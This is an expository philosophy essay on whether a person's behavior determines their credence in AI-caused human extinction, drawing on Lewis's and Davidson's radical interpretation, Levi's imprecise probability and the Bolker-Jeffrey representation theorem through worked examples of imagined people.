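# Radical interpretation and whether behavior fixes a credence in AI catastrophe

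## What it means to say that behavior fixes a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a person has one credence rather than another. Interpretivists say that a person's credences are whichever ones best make sense of what the person does, given their evidence. Radical interpretation is the related project of working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts that presuppose none of them. It is difficult to apply to credences about AI catastrophe, which here means human extinction caused by AI, because so little of what most people do depends on whether it will happen.

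Ruth and Martin live almost identical lives. They teach at the same school, pay into the same pension, have two children each and read the same newspaper. Neither works with AI, and neither has ever donated to or voted for anything connected with it. A friend of both says that Ruth gives AI catastrophe a 1 percent chance and Martin gives it 30 percent. If the friend is right, something about Ruth and Martin makes the description true, but it is not obvious what, because a full record of what they have done would show almost no difference between them.

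### Credence, utility and fire insurance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the standard account, on which credences obey the rules of probability. A person's credences in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1, so Ruth, whose credence in AI catastrophe is 1 percent, has a credence of 99 percent that it won't happen. A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the outcome will come about. On this account, an act is a reasonable choice if no available alternative has a higher expected utility.

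Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), use the example of buying fire insurance. A householder who buys a policy does not expect a fire, but her purchase makes sense because a small credence in a fire multiplied by a large loss can exceed the premium.

An observer could work back from the purchase to her credence in a fire. Suppose paying the premium would lower her utility by 1 unit and an uninsured fire would lower it by 1,000. If her credence is c, going without insurance has an expected loss of 1,000 × c, so buying is better for her whenever c is above 0.001. An observer who knows both utilities and sees her buy can conclude that her credence is above one in a thousand, but nothing more exact. Her choices at other premiums would narrow the range. If she would buy when the premium lowered her utility by 5 units but not when it lowered it by 6, her credence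 is between 0.005 and 0.006.

This assumes that the observer knows how bad a fire would be for her. If she would lose 10,000 units instead, the same choices would put her credence between 0.0005 and 0.0006. Her choices constrain only the product of the credence and the loss, so the observer needs independent evidence about one to work out the other. Such evidence is often available for houses, since people buy, sell, repair and mortgage them. It is much harder to find for AI catastrophe, since nobody sells insurance against human extinction and no such policy could pay out.

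### Interpretivism and its rivals

Interpretivism is the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. On this view, the friend's description of Martin is true if the best overall assignment of credences and utilities to him includes a 30 percent credence in AI catastrophe. There is no further question of whether he really has that credence. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held a view of this kind.

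Edward Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that it is a myth that David Lewis was an interpretivist in Davidson's sense. Lewis called himself "a robust realist" about beliefs and desires, and took them to be inner states that cause behavior. On his view, which belief an inner state is depends mostly on the role such states typically play in creatures of the same kind. Elliott allows that Lewis counts as an interpretivist if the word covers every view on which standards of rational belief and action help to make beliefs what they are. And Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, does say that having an attitude is a matter of what the best scheme of interpretation for one's kind assigns. Lewis's view allows an interpreter of Martin to look beyond him to other people, including the few whose work or money does depend on the prospect of AI catastrophe.

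A simpler view identifies credences with betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if some proposition is true and nothing otherwise. On the betting view, having a credence of 30 percent in the proposition simply means being willing to pay up to 30 cents for the ticket. This works tolerably for horse races. But a ticket on human extinction pays only when nobody is left to collect, so Ruth and Martin should both refuse to pay anything for it. Taken literally, the betting view then implies that each of them has a credence of zero, which is not what their friend meant. Interpretivists avoid this result because they consider all of a person's conduct and allow for what the person wants, including what a dollar would be worth at the time.

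Other philosophers hold that credences are real inner states, which behavior reveals but does not constitute. On this view, Ruth and Martin could have different credences even if they would always make the same choices. Part of the case for this view rests on imagined people who have beliefs but no preferences. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey held instead that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. According to Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, philosophers now often dismiss Ramsey's approach out of hand as behaviorism. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes credence as a measure of comparative confidence that shows up in bets and other choices. Both sides could accept that description, but they disagree about whether showing up in choices is part of what confidence is or only a symptom of it.

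### How the facts determine the facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis says the interpreter is only a way of dramatizing his question, "how do the facts determine these facts?", and that he is not asking how anyone could discover them. Better brain scanners or longer interviews would help somebody find out what Martin thinks, but they would not explain what makes it the case that he thinks it.

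Lewis assumes that two people who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe. This leaves room for Ruth and Martin to have different credences, because they have different brains and would no doubt act differently in some situations. If they were perfect duplicates, it could not be true that Ruth's credence was 1 percent and not 30, while Martin's was 30 and not 1. Lewis allows that the two numbers might be equally correct, but only if both were equally correct for both people.

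The relevant behavior includes what a person would do as well as what they have done. Elliott gives the example of Karl's fear of clowns. Karl may be disposed to run at the sight of red noses and silly shoes even if no circus ever comes to town, and that disposition is an important part of his fear. Similarly, Martin might be disposed to take his children out of school and go traveling after one more alarming news report, while Ruth would turn the page. They would differ in this way even if the report never appeared. An argument that behavior doesn't fix Martin's credence therefore has to cover his dispositions as well as his actual behavior.

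### Ignorance, underdetermination and indeterminacy

Somebody who says "there's no telling what Martin's credence is" could mean several things. The simplest is that Martin has a definite credence but nobody, perhaps not even Martin, knows what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises distinguishing a belief from other people's attempts to elicit it and from the believer's own access to it. Either of those can go wrong even when the belief is definite.

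Underdetermination means that the available facts fit more than one interpretation. How serious it is depends on which facts are available. Martin's bank statements fit almost any credence in AI catastrophe, but fewer credences remain once we add everything he would say and do in any circumstances. When we have only a sample of the facts, underdetermination may only be a reason to collect more.

Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact about which of several credences Martin has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* makes the same distinction for W. V. O. Quine's earlier thesis about translation. Quine meant that there is no determinate meaning to discover, rather than that meanings are hard to discover.

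Underdetermination implies indeterminacy only with a premise like the interpretivist's. Suppose that all the facts that bear on interpreting Martin, known and unknown, leave credences of 1 percent and 30 percent tied. If having a credence consists in being best interpreted as having it, neither number can be the uniquely correct one. For someone who thinks that credences are inner states, the same tie would show only that behavior is poor evidence of them. Lewis accepts the indeterminacy in his postscripts, where he says that a person's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the best schemes of interpretation tie and conflict. He describes two natural ways to talk about attitudes in such cases. One is to keep only what the tied schemes agree on, so that Martin's credence is at least 1 percent and at most 30 percent. The other, which Lewis calls more daring, is to say that Martin has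 every attitude that any of the tied schemes assigns, and so has both credences.

Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, draws a related distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. Theorists often represent a person's opinion by a credal set, a set of probability functions, instead of a single number. Levi points out that such a set can represent two different things. It can be a list of hypotheses about one definite credence hidden in a "black box", in which case the credence is precise and only our measurement of it is imprecise. Or it can represent the judgment itself, when the person treats every function in the set as permissible for making decisions and does not settle on any one of them.

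Levi uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg to show that this difference can matter to what people do. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 if a red ball is drawn or $100 if a black one is, many people choose red. Offered $100 on "red or yellow" or $100 on "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities lets both choices maximize expected utility, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. Levi explains the choices by saying that a reasonable person can put the probability of red at one third and leave that of black open anywhere between zero and two thirds. Each bet is then best on some permissible probability function, so expected utility does not decide between them and the person is free to go by the worst case. This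 explanation requires that the person not be acting on a single hidden probability for black.

For Levi, indeterminate judgment is something definite about a person. It can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not support any particular number. A tie between interpretations need not involve any such judgment. Martin may reason and choose exactly like a man with one precise credence, while several precise credences account for him equally well. Levi mentions such a view in a footnote and sets it aside because the difference does not affect his argument, but it is the possibility that matters most in Martin's case.

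### The argument for wide indeterminacy

The argument that Martin's credence is widely indeterminate goes as follows.

1. A person's credence in AI catastrophe is whatever the best interpretation of that person assigns.
2. Few of the things a person does, or would do, depend on how likely AI catastrophe is.
3. Apart from what the person does and would do, interpretation has little to go on.
4. So interpretations that assign very different credences can do equally well.
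5. So there is no fact about which of those credences the person has.

Step 2 holds even though extinction is a far larger loss than the insured house, and even Ruth's 1 percent credence implies a large expected loss. Expected utility compares one act with another, so a loss that is equally likely whichever act the person chooses does not affect the comparison. Suppose Martin is deciding whether to spend August painting the kitchen or staying at the seaside. Neither choice changes the probability of AI catastrophe. If he would also prefer the seaside by the same margin whether or not a catastrophe comes years later, his credence makes no difference to the decision.

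His pension is different, because the money does him no good if the catastrophe comes first. But if saving leaves him 3 units better off when he lives to retire and 1 unit worse off when he does not, saving is the better choice at any credence in catastrophe below 75 percent. Ruth's and Martin's credences are both well below that. We can test step 2 against the real behavior of the household that keeps saving, the investors who buy long bonds, and the researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent and goes on working.

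The case of the researcher also bears on step 3, because what people say is surely evidence of what they believe. Lewis's preferred method treats speech as one more kind of behavior to explain, so Martin's saying "thirty percent" over dinner is some evidence of his credence, but he might have said it for another reason, such as wanting to agree with the host. Karl's case tests step 3 in a different way. Lewis requires that the beliefs we ascribe to Karl be reasonable for someone with his evidence, which could rule out many credences that his acts leave open. The imagined person whose beliefs extend only a few hundred miles shows how much depends on this requirement.

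Two cases bear on step 4. Davidson's speaker has the same preferences whether the credence is half a percent or 50 percent, and Mr. Smith faces an operation that may change what money is worth to him. Both cases raise the possibility that a person's choices do not fix a credence even when they depend on the event. The four interpreters who disagree about what is reasonable test how wide the range in step 4 is, since a stricter standard of reasonable belief rules out more credences.

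Lewis grants that indeterminacy can arise when no interpretation fits a person perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But if somebody proved to him that two conflicting interpretations both satisfied every known constraint perfectly, he would resist the move to step 5 and conclude that some constraint was missing. He states this as a credo and does not argue for it. Those who think that credences are inner states reject the argument earlier, at step 1. The case of the monk who has beliefs but no preferences tests whether they are right.

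## Lewis's Karl: interpreting a person from the physical facts

Lewis left the details of Karl's life open. Suppose that Karl has read several long articles about AI risk over the past year and has changed nothing in his life since. He pays into the same pension, sees the same friends and gives to the same charities. An interpreter who knows every physical fact about him could assign him a credence in AI catastrophe of 1 percent or 30 percent, and needs a reason to prefer one.

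### The 1974 version

Lewis places six constraints on the interpreter. Two of them, rationalization and charity, apply directly to Karl's beliefs and desires, and the others mostly concern his language. Rationalization requires that the ascribed credences and utilities make Karl's actions reasonable choices. The interpreter starts from bodily movements, because it is a physical fact that Karl's fingers follow a certain path, but saying that he is signing a check already interprets him. What Karl's body does at a given moment must have at least as much expected utility, under the ascribed credences and utilities, as anything else it could do then.

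Charity requires that the ascribed beliefs and desires be reasonable given the life Karl has led. Lewis's preferred version allows for differences in experience, while a cruder one would simply give Karl our own beliefs wherever possible. On Lewis's version, there should be some inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. There should also be a shared set of basic values behind his desires and ours. The match is only rough because upbringing makes a difference. Karl's childhood might have taught him to distrust quick generalizations, for example, or given him a taste for raw eel.

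Rationalization does little to settle what Karl thinks about AI. As Elliott notes, the 1974 principle covers what Karl does but doesn't mention what he is disposed to do. His pension payments would be reasonable whether his credence in catastrophe were 1 percent or 30 percent, and so would nearly everything else he does in a year. The interpreter therefore has to rely mostly on Charity. If the articles quoted well-informed researchers who put the risk at 10 percent, it would be hard to explain why Karl had a credence of one in a billion, or of 99 percent, after reading them. Between those extremes, the answer depends on what the interpreter considers a reasonable response to the articles, and interpreters may disagree.

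As Elliott summarizes the 1974 theory, the correct interpretation is the one that does best overall on rationalization and charity. If several tie for best, it is indeterminate which of them is true. So on this version, Karl's credence is indeterminate across whatever range charity does not rule out.

### Principles of fit and humanity

Lewis later judged the 1974 paper too behavioristic and too focused on the individual. His mature theory starts from folk psychology, the largely unspoken understanding that people use to explain and predict one another. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis compares it to our knowledge of grammar, because we can tell which explanations conform to its principles without being able to list the principles. Folk psychology associates each mental state with a typical causal role, meaning its usual causes and effects. A belief or a pain is whatever inner state typically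 fills the corresponding role.

Elliott divides the principles for assigning contents to these states into two groups. Principles of fit connect contents to causal roles. If a state is an intention to raise one's hand, for example, it should typically cause the hand to go up. For a whole system of beliefs and desires, Elliott states the principle with two functions. P assigns a probability to each possible world, that is, to each complete way things might be. U assigns each world a utility. P(· | e) is what P becomes after the person takes in evidence e. Karl's present state has the content given by P and U only if two conditions hold for every possible stream of evidence e:

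- e would put him into a state whose content is given by P(· | e) and U.
- In that state, he would do whatever maximizes expected utility by P(· | e) and U.

Elliott's version of the expected utility of an act a weights the utility of each world w by P(w | e and a). Lewis preferred a slightly different rule, based on what an act would cause, but Elliott thinks the difference hardly matters here.

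Principles of humanity favor contents that are more reasonable or intelligible. Lewis mentions three kinds of limit. Some basic desires make no sense, such as a craving for a saucer of mud that serves no further purpose. Some hypotheses are too implausible for anyone to take seriously before seeing evidence. Some contents are too gerrymandered, such as a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for life lasting an even number of weeks. In Elliott's account, fit comes first, and principles of humanity mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well.

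### What Karl would do on other evidence

The words "every possible stream of evidence" add a great deal to the interpreter's data. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has described Lewis's theory as a vote among principles, in which charity ranks interpretations by how well they suit Karl's evidence and rationalization ranks them by how well they suit his behavior. Elliott objects that neither ranking would depend on what Karl would have done if he had read different articles, or on what he would do after reading another one tomorrow. Both matter under the principle of fit, which requires the interpretation of Karl's state today to agree with the interpretation of his state before he did his reading and of every state that new evidence could put him into.

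Suppose Karl learned, from sources he could not reasonably doubt, that AI would kill everyone within a year. He would presumably stop his pension payments, leave his job and spend the time with his family. The interpreter could infer that Karl's credence today is not exactly zero, because standard updating on evidence can never raise a credence of zero. The interpreter could also learn a good deal about what Karl wants when he has a year to live. But this behavior wouldn't help the interpreter decide whether Karl's credence today is 1 percent or 30 percent, because either would have risen to nearly 100 percent by the time he left his job.

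A less conclusive warning is a better test. In the earlier pension example, saving was the better choice at any credence in catastrophe below 75 percent. Suppose the same figures apply to Karl, and he hears an official announcement that is 50 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By the usual rule for updating, the announcement multiplies his odds of catastrophe by 50. A credence of 30 percent (odds of 3 to 7) would rise to about 96 percent, and Karl would stop saving. A credence of 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) would rise only to about 34 percent, and he would carry on saving.

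So Karl's dispositions can separate the two credences if the interpreter knows how much weight he gives to the announcement, but that weight is itself part of P. If Karl would stop saving, he might have started at 30 percent and treated the announcement as 50 times likelier if catastrophe was coming, or started at 1 percent and treated it as about 2,100 times likelier. In either case he would end up at about 96 percent and stop saving.

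The interpreter could try to rule out one of these interpretations by asking how likely Karl thinks such an announcement is. Suppose he gives it one chance in a thousand. Both interpretations can accommodate this and give him the same credence after hearing the announcement. They differ only in his credence if no announcement comes, which would be about 0.9 percent on one interpretation and 29.9 percent on the other. But he would go on saving at either credence, just as he does now.

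Karl's reactions to other warnings are some evidence of how much he trusts a statement about AI. If he has moderate trust in official statements about floods and epidemics, it would be odd to suppose he treats one about AI as almost infallible. This inference relies on the principle of humanity, since the principle of fit permits any pattern of trust that matches his behavior. It is also weaker for extinction than for floods, because Karl has seen flood warnings turn out true and false, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

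An interpreter could also imagine giving Karl a choice that does depend on whether his credence is nearer 1 percent or 30, such as a place in a shelter at a price worth paying only if the risk is above 10 percent. But the offer itself might change his credence. Elliott gives the example of a cyclist who meets another cyclist head-on. He would most like to change lanes, would next prefer to ride on and let the other go around, and would least like to stop. If he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might suspect that the other rider couldn't either, and so he would stop. His choice would not reveal how he had ranked the remaining options before, because losing one option changed his beliefs. Karl might similarly take the offer of a shelter as a sign that somebody knows something about the risk. If he accepted, the interpreter would learn about his credence after the offer and would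 still have to work out what it was before.

### Worlds that are alike for Karl

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) describes a more general limit on what fit can establish. Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. He shows that fit depends only on the total probability of each class of equivalent worlds and the probability-weighted average utility within it. An interpreter can therefore redistribute probability and utility within a class without changing any prediction about what the person would do, as long as the total and the average stay the same.

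Many worlds that contain an AI catastrophe are equivalent, in this sense, to worlds that do not. Suppose Karl lives an ordinary life and dies at eighty. In one world humanity carries on, and in another AI kills everyone the following year. Karl's evidence and behavior are the same in both. An extinction within his lifetime can also have an equivalent, if it comes without warning. Karl's evidence and behavior would be the same if he died at that moment of a burst artery and everyone else survived.

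Among the worlds in which Karl dies at eighty, let those in which humanity carries on have a utility of 100. On one interpretation, his credence that extinction follows his death is 1 percent, and he gives that outcome a utility of 0. The average utility of the worlds in which he dies at eighty is then 99. On another interpretation, his credence is 30 percent, but he gives extinction a utility of about 96.7 because he doesn't much mind what happens after he dies. The average is again 99, so the two interpretations fit his behavior equally well.

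Asking him to donate to a campaign against the risk would not distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose that on either one he thinks a donation would halve the chance of extinction. If his credence is 1 percent, the donation lowers it by half a percentage point and reduces his expected loss by 0.5 units. If his credence is 30 percent, the donation lowers it by 15 points, but he would lose only about 3.3 units from extinction, so his expected loss again falls by 0.5. He would therefore give the same amount in both cases.

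Lewis used this result to argue that fit is not enough. His own examples are preposterous interpretations, on which the subject expects the world to break every pattern it has shown so far, or wants everything he doesn't observe to be horrendously nasty. Principles of humanity easily rule those out. It is less clear that they rule out either interpretation of Karl, since a man who thinks extinction unlikely and would hate it is a familiar sort of person, and so is one who thinks it fairly likely and cares mainly about what happens while he is alive.

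The rest of Karl's conduct can still favor one interpretation over the other. If he goes without holidays to leave money to his grandchildren, it would be strange to say that he hardly minds whether they are killed the year after he dies. An interpretation on which he values their bank balances but not their survival could fit his behavior, but the principle of humanity would surely rule it out. The interpretation with the lower credence therefore looks better for this Karl. If he had no children and never showed much interest in the distant future, the two interpretations might be equally good.

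Lewis also breaks ties between interpretations by favoring the more natural one. His example is quaddition, an invented operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number is large enough. Everything a schoolchild has done so far with a plus sign might fit an intention to quadd. On Lewis's view the child still intends to add, because addition is more natural and is the default when there is no reason to choose otherwise. This does not settle Karl's credence that AI will kill everyone. The proposition is the same whether he gives it 1 percent or 30, and neither number is more natural than the other in Lewis's sense.

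Humanity excludes one extreme explanation of Karl's inaction. The philosopher Robert Williams describes an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that what she is about to do is the only thing she can do. If Karl were like that, anything he did would count as reasonable at any credence. Elliott replies that nobody with sensible starting beliefs and a normal life would come to think this way. But we still couldn't infer Karl's credence from his inaction if he merely believed that nothing he does will affect whether AI kills everyone, and for most people that is quite a reasonable belief.

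### Karl and others of his kind

The data so far have all come from Karl's own actual and possible behavior, but Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, adds that an interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's whole kind. He illustrates this with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state in a working 58C counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A defective 58C in the same state also has that number in register 17, even if the state has quite different effects there. Similarly, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people, although nothing in his own conduct would lead an interpreter to say so.

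Using the scheme that works best for people in general could make Karl's credence in AI catastrophe much more definite than his own life does. Suppose human brains record confidence in a uniform way, so that the same feature of a person's brain state goes with taking an umbrella at a 30 percent chance of rain and with insuring a boat at a 30 percent chance of a storm. If Karl's brain has that feature in connection with AI catastrophe, the scheme would assign him a credence of 30 percent, even if he never has occasion to act on it. The evidence for the scheme would come from other cases, such as those involving rain and boats.

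Whether brains work like this is an empirical question, and Lewis did not assume that they do. In *Reduction of Mind* he treats a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, and leaves open whether it divides into smaller states that each have content. No two people share an entire system, so if the brain has no separate feature for confidence about AI, the interpreter has to generalize from people whose total states resemble Karl's only in some respects, and there may be several equally good ways to do that.

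The choice of kind is also a problem. Karl is a human being, an adult, a newspaper reader and a man of a certain period and education, and these kinds might favor different schemes. Lewis accepts that this can add to the indeterminacy. He also allows that people's brains might differ so much that Karl's relevant kind contains only Karl and the versions of him that might have existed. In that case, other people's behavior would not help us interpret him.

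An interpreter who examines Karl's brain still needs to study behavior. On Lewis's view, an inner state has its content because of what it typically does, so an interpreter who had a perfect scan but didn't know how such states affect conduct would not know what Karl believed. Friedman and Duede (2026) make a related argument about language models in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers have tried to find out whether these models have anything like beliefs by mapping their internal representations onto everyday psychological categories. Friedman and Duede consider such methods too fragile to settle the question without behavioral evidence.

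### Near-enough rationality

Elliott argues that, for Lewis, the best interpretation of a person is the one that conforms to the ordinary expectations of folk psychology, even when another would make the person seem more rational. Folk psychology, as Lewis understands it, credits people with modest rationality and predicts that they will overlook things, put things off and believe different things on different days. Critics often take Lewis to hold that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person as rational as possible, which Elliott considers a mistake.

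This tends to widen the range of credences that Karl might have. Suppose he has always wanted to see Patagonia and plans to go when he retires. Waiting is better by 5 units if he lives to retire, because he will have more time, and worse by 20 units if an AI catastrophe comes first. Waiting is then the better choice only if his credence in a catastrophe before retirement is below 20 percent. If Karl had to be ideally rational, the interpreter could conclude from his waiting that his credence was below 20 percent. But people often put off trips, even when they believe they may never get another chance to make them. Karl could therefore have a credence of 30 percent and still not have booked the flight, which would be an ordinary lapse in rationality.

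The allowance has limits. Suppose Karl faced dozens of such choices, including ones about a career change, a house and a second child, and always acted as though the risk was negligible. An interpreter who maintained that his credence was really 30 percent would have to add another lapse for each choice. Lewis thinks that stories about mental states that habitually break the principles of folk psychology stop making sense at some point, though he says exactly where that point lies is a matter of "semantic indecision". Karl's one postponed trip is nowhere near it, but someone with many relevant choices to make might get there.

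According to Elliott, Lewis also doubted that real people have degrees of belief as exact as the functions P and U suggest. If he was right, even a perfect record of Karl's dispositions might determine only a range for his credence. That range might be something like 25 to 35 percent instead of exactly 30 percent, but this imprecision would not by itself make 1 percent and 30 percent equally correct.

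### Rare situations and missing constraints

Folk psychology developed for everyday use, and Lewis thought it left many rare or peculiar cases unsettled. People often read something alarming and then go back to work, as Karl does, and we have plenty of ordinary explanations for it, such as disbelief, helplessness and distraction. But the situation that would help us choose between these explanations is rare. We have no experience of how somebody with a 30 percent credence in human extinction normally behaves on hearing that it is now almost certain. Folk psychology therefore provides the least guidance on the dispositions that would be most informative about Karl.

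This is in tension with Lewis's 1974 credo that if two conflicting interpretations perfectly satisfy all the known constraints, some constraint must be missing. Hattiangadi and H. Orri Stefánsson go further and argue that Lewis needs a guarantee, available before anyone examines Karl, that exactly one interpretation will satisfy the constraints. Elliott finds no such requirement in Lewis, who offers uniqueness as a conjecture.

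Taken literally, the conjecture applies to extinction too, since Lewis makes an exception only for details of grammar. When he later showed that fit allows equivalent worlds to be swapped, he concluded that interpretation needed further constraints, including the preference for natural contents, rather than that people's thoughts were radically indeterminate. A defender of Lewis could likewise treat the tie between 1 percent and 30 percent as a reason to look for more constraints.

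But the conjecture concerns only interpretations that satisfy the constraints perfectly. Karl postpones trips and doesn't think everything through, so probably no interpretation of him does. The interpreter then has to choose among compromises, and two of them can be equally good. Lewis also requires the constraints to come from common sense rather than specialist science, because otherwise we would no longer be talking about belief as people ordinarily understand it. It is hard to think of a common-sense principle that favors a credence of 1 percent over 30 percent for a man whose reading, values and conduct are compatible with both. If the fact that Karl shares inner states with other people doesn't break the tie, there may be no further fact that settles which credence he has.

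Lewis's confidence is also easier to share in some cases than in others. In his 1983 paper, he treats it as a "Moorean fact" that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, meaning that we can be surer of this than of any philosophical argument against it. It is similarly obvious that Karl believes he has a pension, but not at all obvious that his credence in AI catastrophe is 30 percent rather than 1 percent. Most people would not be shocked to hear that there was no fact of the matter about his credence.

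Even with such a tie, some facts about Karl's attitude would be determinate. Lewis points out that when it is vague whether a simple mental label applies, some subtler description will definitely apply. For example, it may be neither true nor false that you love somebody, but definitely true that you are in a certain equivocal state of mind. Likewise, Karl might have no definite credence between 1 percent and 30 percent, even if he would definitely ignore one more alarming article and stop saving after a government announcement.

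## Davidson's speaker: the same preferences at half a percent and at 50 percent

Karl's interpreter knew every physical fact about him, but Davidson's starts with much less. Suppose Nadia speaks a language that nobody else understands. For any two of her sentences, the interpreter can find out which one she would rather have true, but doesn't know what either means. Davidson thought that an interpreter who also watched what happened around her could work out her credences, her utilities and the meanings of her words. He describes the procedure in an essay that first appeared in 1980 and is reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004).

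### From preferences to meanings

Davidson chose this starting point because more familiar kinds of evidence mix two unknowns. Nadia's acts reflect both her credences and her utilities, as the purchase of fire insurance did. Her assent to a sentence reflects both what she believes and what the sentence means. Ramsey had shown how to separate beliefs from desires by studying choices among gambles, but an experimenter has to describe the gambles in words and assume that the subject understands them as intended. Davidson wanted evidence that didn't require this assumption. Nadia's preferences about which sentences are true depend on her beliefs, her desires and what she means by the sentences, so he hoped to extract all three from those preferences.

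It is not obvious how anyone could observe such a preference. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that when Nadia picks one sentence over another, she may want it to be true or may just believe that it is. Davidson's answer, in a later essay, is that an interpreter who used the wrong method to detect the preference would get unintelligible results and could then try another.

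The interpreter must first find Nadia's words for "not", "and" and "or". Davidson does this using the decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which gives every proposition a credence and a utility. A proposition's utility for Nadia is roughly how much she would welcome the news that it was true. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is no news, so we can set its utility at 0. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a tautology is also a weighted average of the utilities of any proposition and its negation. So if rain would be good news for Nadia, the absence of rain would have to be bad news.

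This gives the interpreter a test that works whatever the sentences are about. Suppose Nadia's language has a symbol that joins two sentences into a longer one, and the interpreter suspects it means "not both". If it does, joining a sentence to itself produces its negation, and certain longer combinations are tautologies whatever their parts mean. The interpreter can check whether Nadia ever ranks a sentence and its supposed negation both above such a tautology, or both below it. According to Davidson, if she never does this for any of her sentences, and she is not indifferent among them, the symbol can only mean "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from that one connective.

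The interpreter can now apply Jeffrey's rule for combining propositions. If s and t cannot both be true, then

u(s or t) = [p(s)·u(s) + p(t)·u(t)] / [p(s) + p(t)]

where p stands for credence and u for utility. When t is the negation of s, the left side is the utility of a tautology, which is 0, and rearranging the rule gives a formula for the credence:

p(s) = 1 / (1 − u(s)/u(not s))

Suppose Nadia gives AI catastrophe a utility of −5 and its absence a utility of 0.556. The formula puts her credence in catastrophe at 10 percent.

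At this stage the interpreter has a credence and a utility for each of Nadia's sentences but doesn't know what any of them is about. The last step is to work out their meanings. In Davidson's example, the speaker has a high credence in a sentence when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, so the interpreter tentatively takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For matters that Nadia can't observe, the interpreter looks at what she treats as evidence. Her sentence about AI catastrophe is presumably one of these, and the interpreter might recognize it by the reports about computers that raise her credence in it.

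### What her preferences fix

The procedure requires Nadia's preferences to determine her utilities, including the −5 and the 0.556. Davidson, like Lewis, relied here on a representation theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for Jeffrey's theory. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the rules her preferences must obey for the theorem to apply.

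Nadia must rank all propositions except contradictions, and her ranking must be continuous in a certain sense. Two further rules concern "or". Under the averaging rule, if A and B cannot both be true and she prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" between them.

The impartiality rule applies when she is indifferent between two propositions. Suppose she thinks it would be equally bad if AI killed everyone with a virus or with drones. She then compares "virus or cure" with "drones or cure", where "cure" is a third possibility that excludes both disasters, such as everyone living to see a cure for cancer. If she prefers "drones or cure", she must think the virus likelier than the drones, because the likelier disaster lowers the average more. If she ranks the two combinations equally, she must think the two disasters equally likely, and the rule requires her to rank them equally when any other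 possibility that excludes both disasters replaces the cure.

So Nadia's preferences do reveal how likely she thinks one catastrophe is compared with another that she considers equally bad. But they don't reveal how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Bolker also worked out exactly how far the credences and utilities can change while the preferences stay the same. With the utility of a tautology at 0, we can choose a number c and make two replacements for every proposition X:

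- p(X) becomes p(X)(1 + c·u(X))
- u(X) becomes u(X)/(1 + c·u(X))

The condition is that 1 + c·u(X) is positive for every X. We can also multiply all the utilities by the same positive number without changing the credences.

The new functions represent the same preferences for three reasons. First, the new utilities put all propositions in the same order as the old ones, because u/(1 + c·u) rises whenever u does. Second, the new credences are still probabilities. Each equals the old credence plus c times p(X)·u(X), these products add up as probabilities do, and a tautology keeps a credence of 1 because its utility is 0. Third, the factor 1 + c·u(X) cancels when we multiply credence by utility, so Jeffrey's rule for "or" still holds.

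### Three interpretations of Nadia

Suppose that all of Nadia's utilities lie between −5 and 1, and that AI catastrophe has utility −5 however it comes about. Then c can be anything between −1 and 0.2. Here are the original interpretation, with c = 0, and two others.

| | c = 0.19 | c = 0 | c = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of catastrophe | −100 | −5 | −1 |
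| Credence in no catastrophe | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Utility of no catastrophe | 0.503 | 0.556 | 1 |

If Nadia's credence in catastrophe is half a percent, she thinks it is very unlikely but would be almost unimaginably bad. If her credence is 50 percent, she thinks catastrophe is as likely as not and would be only as bad as its absence would be good. The product of credence and utility is −0.5 for catastrophe and 0.5 for its absence on all three interpretations. Her credence in catastrophe approaches 60 percent as c approaches −1, and zero as c approaches 0.2.

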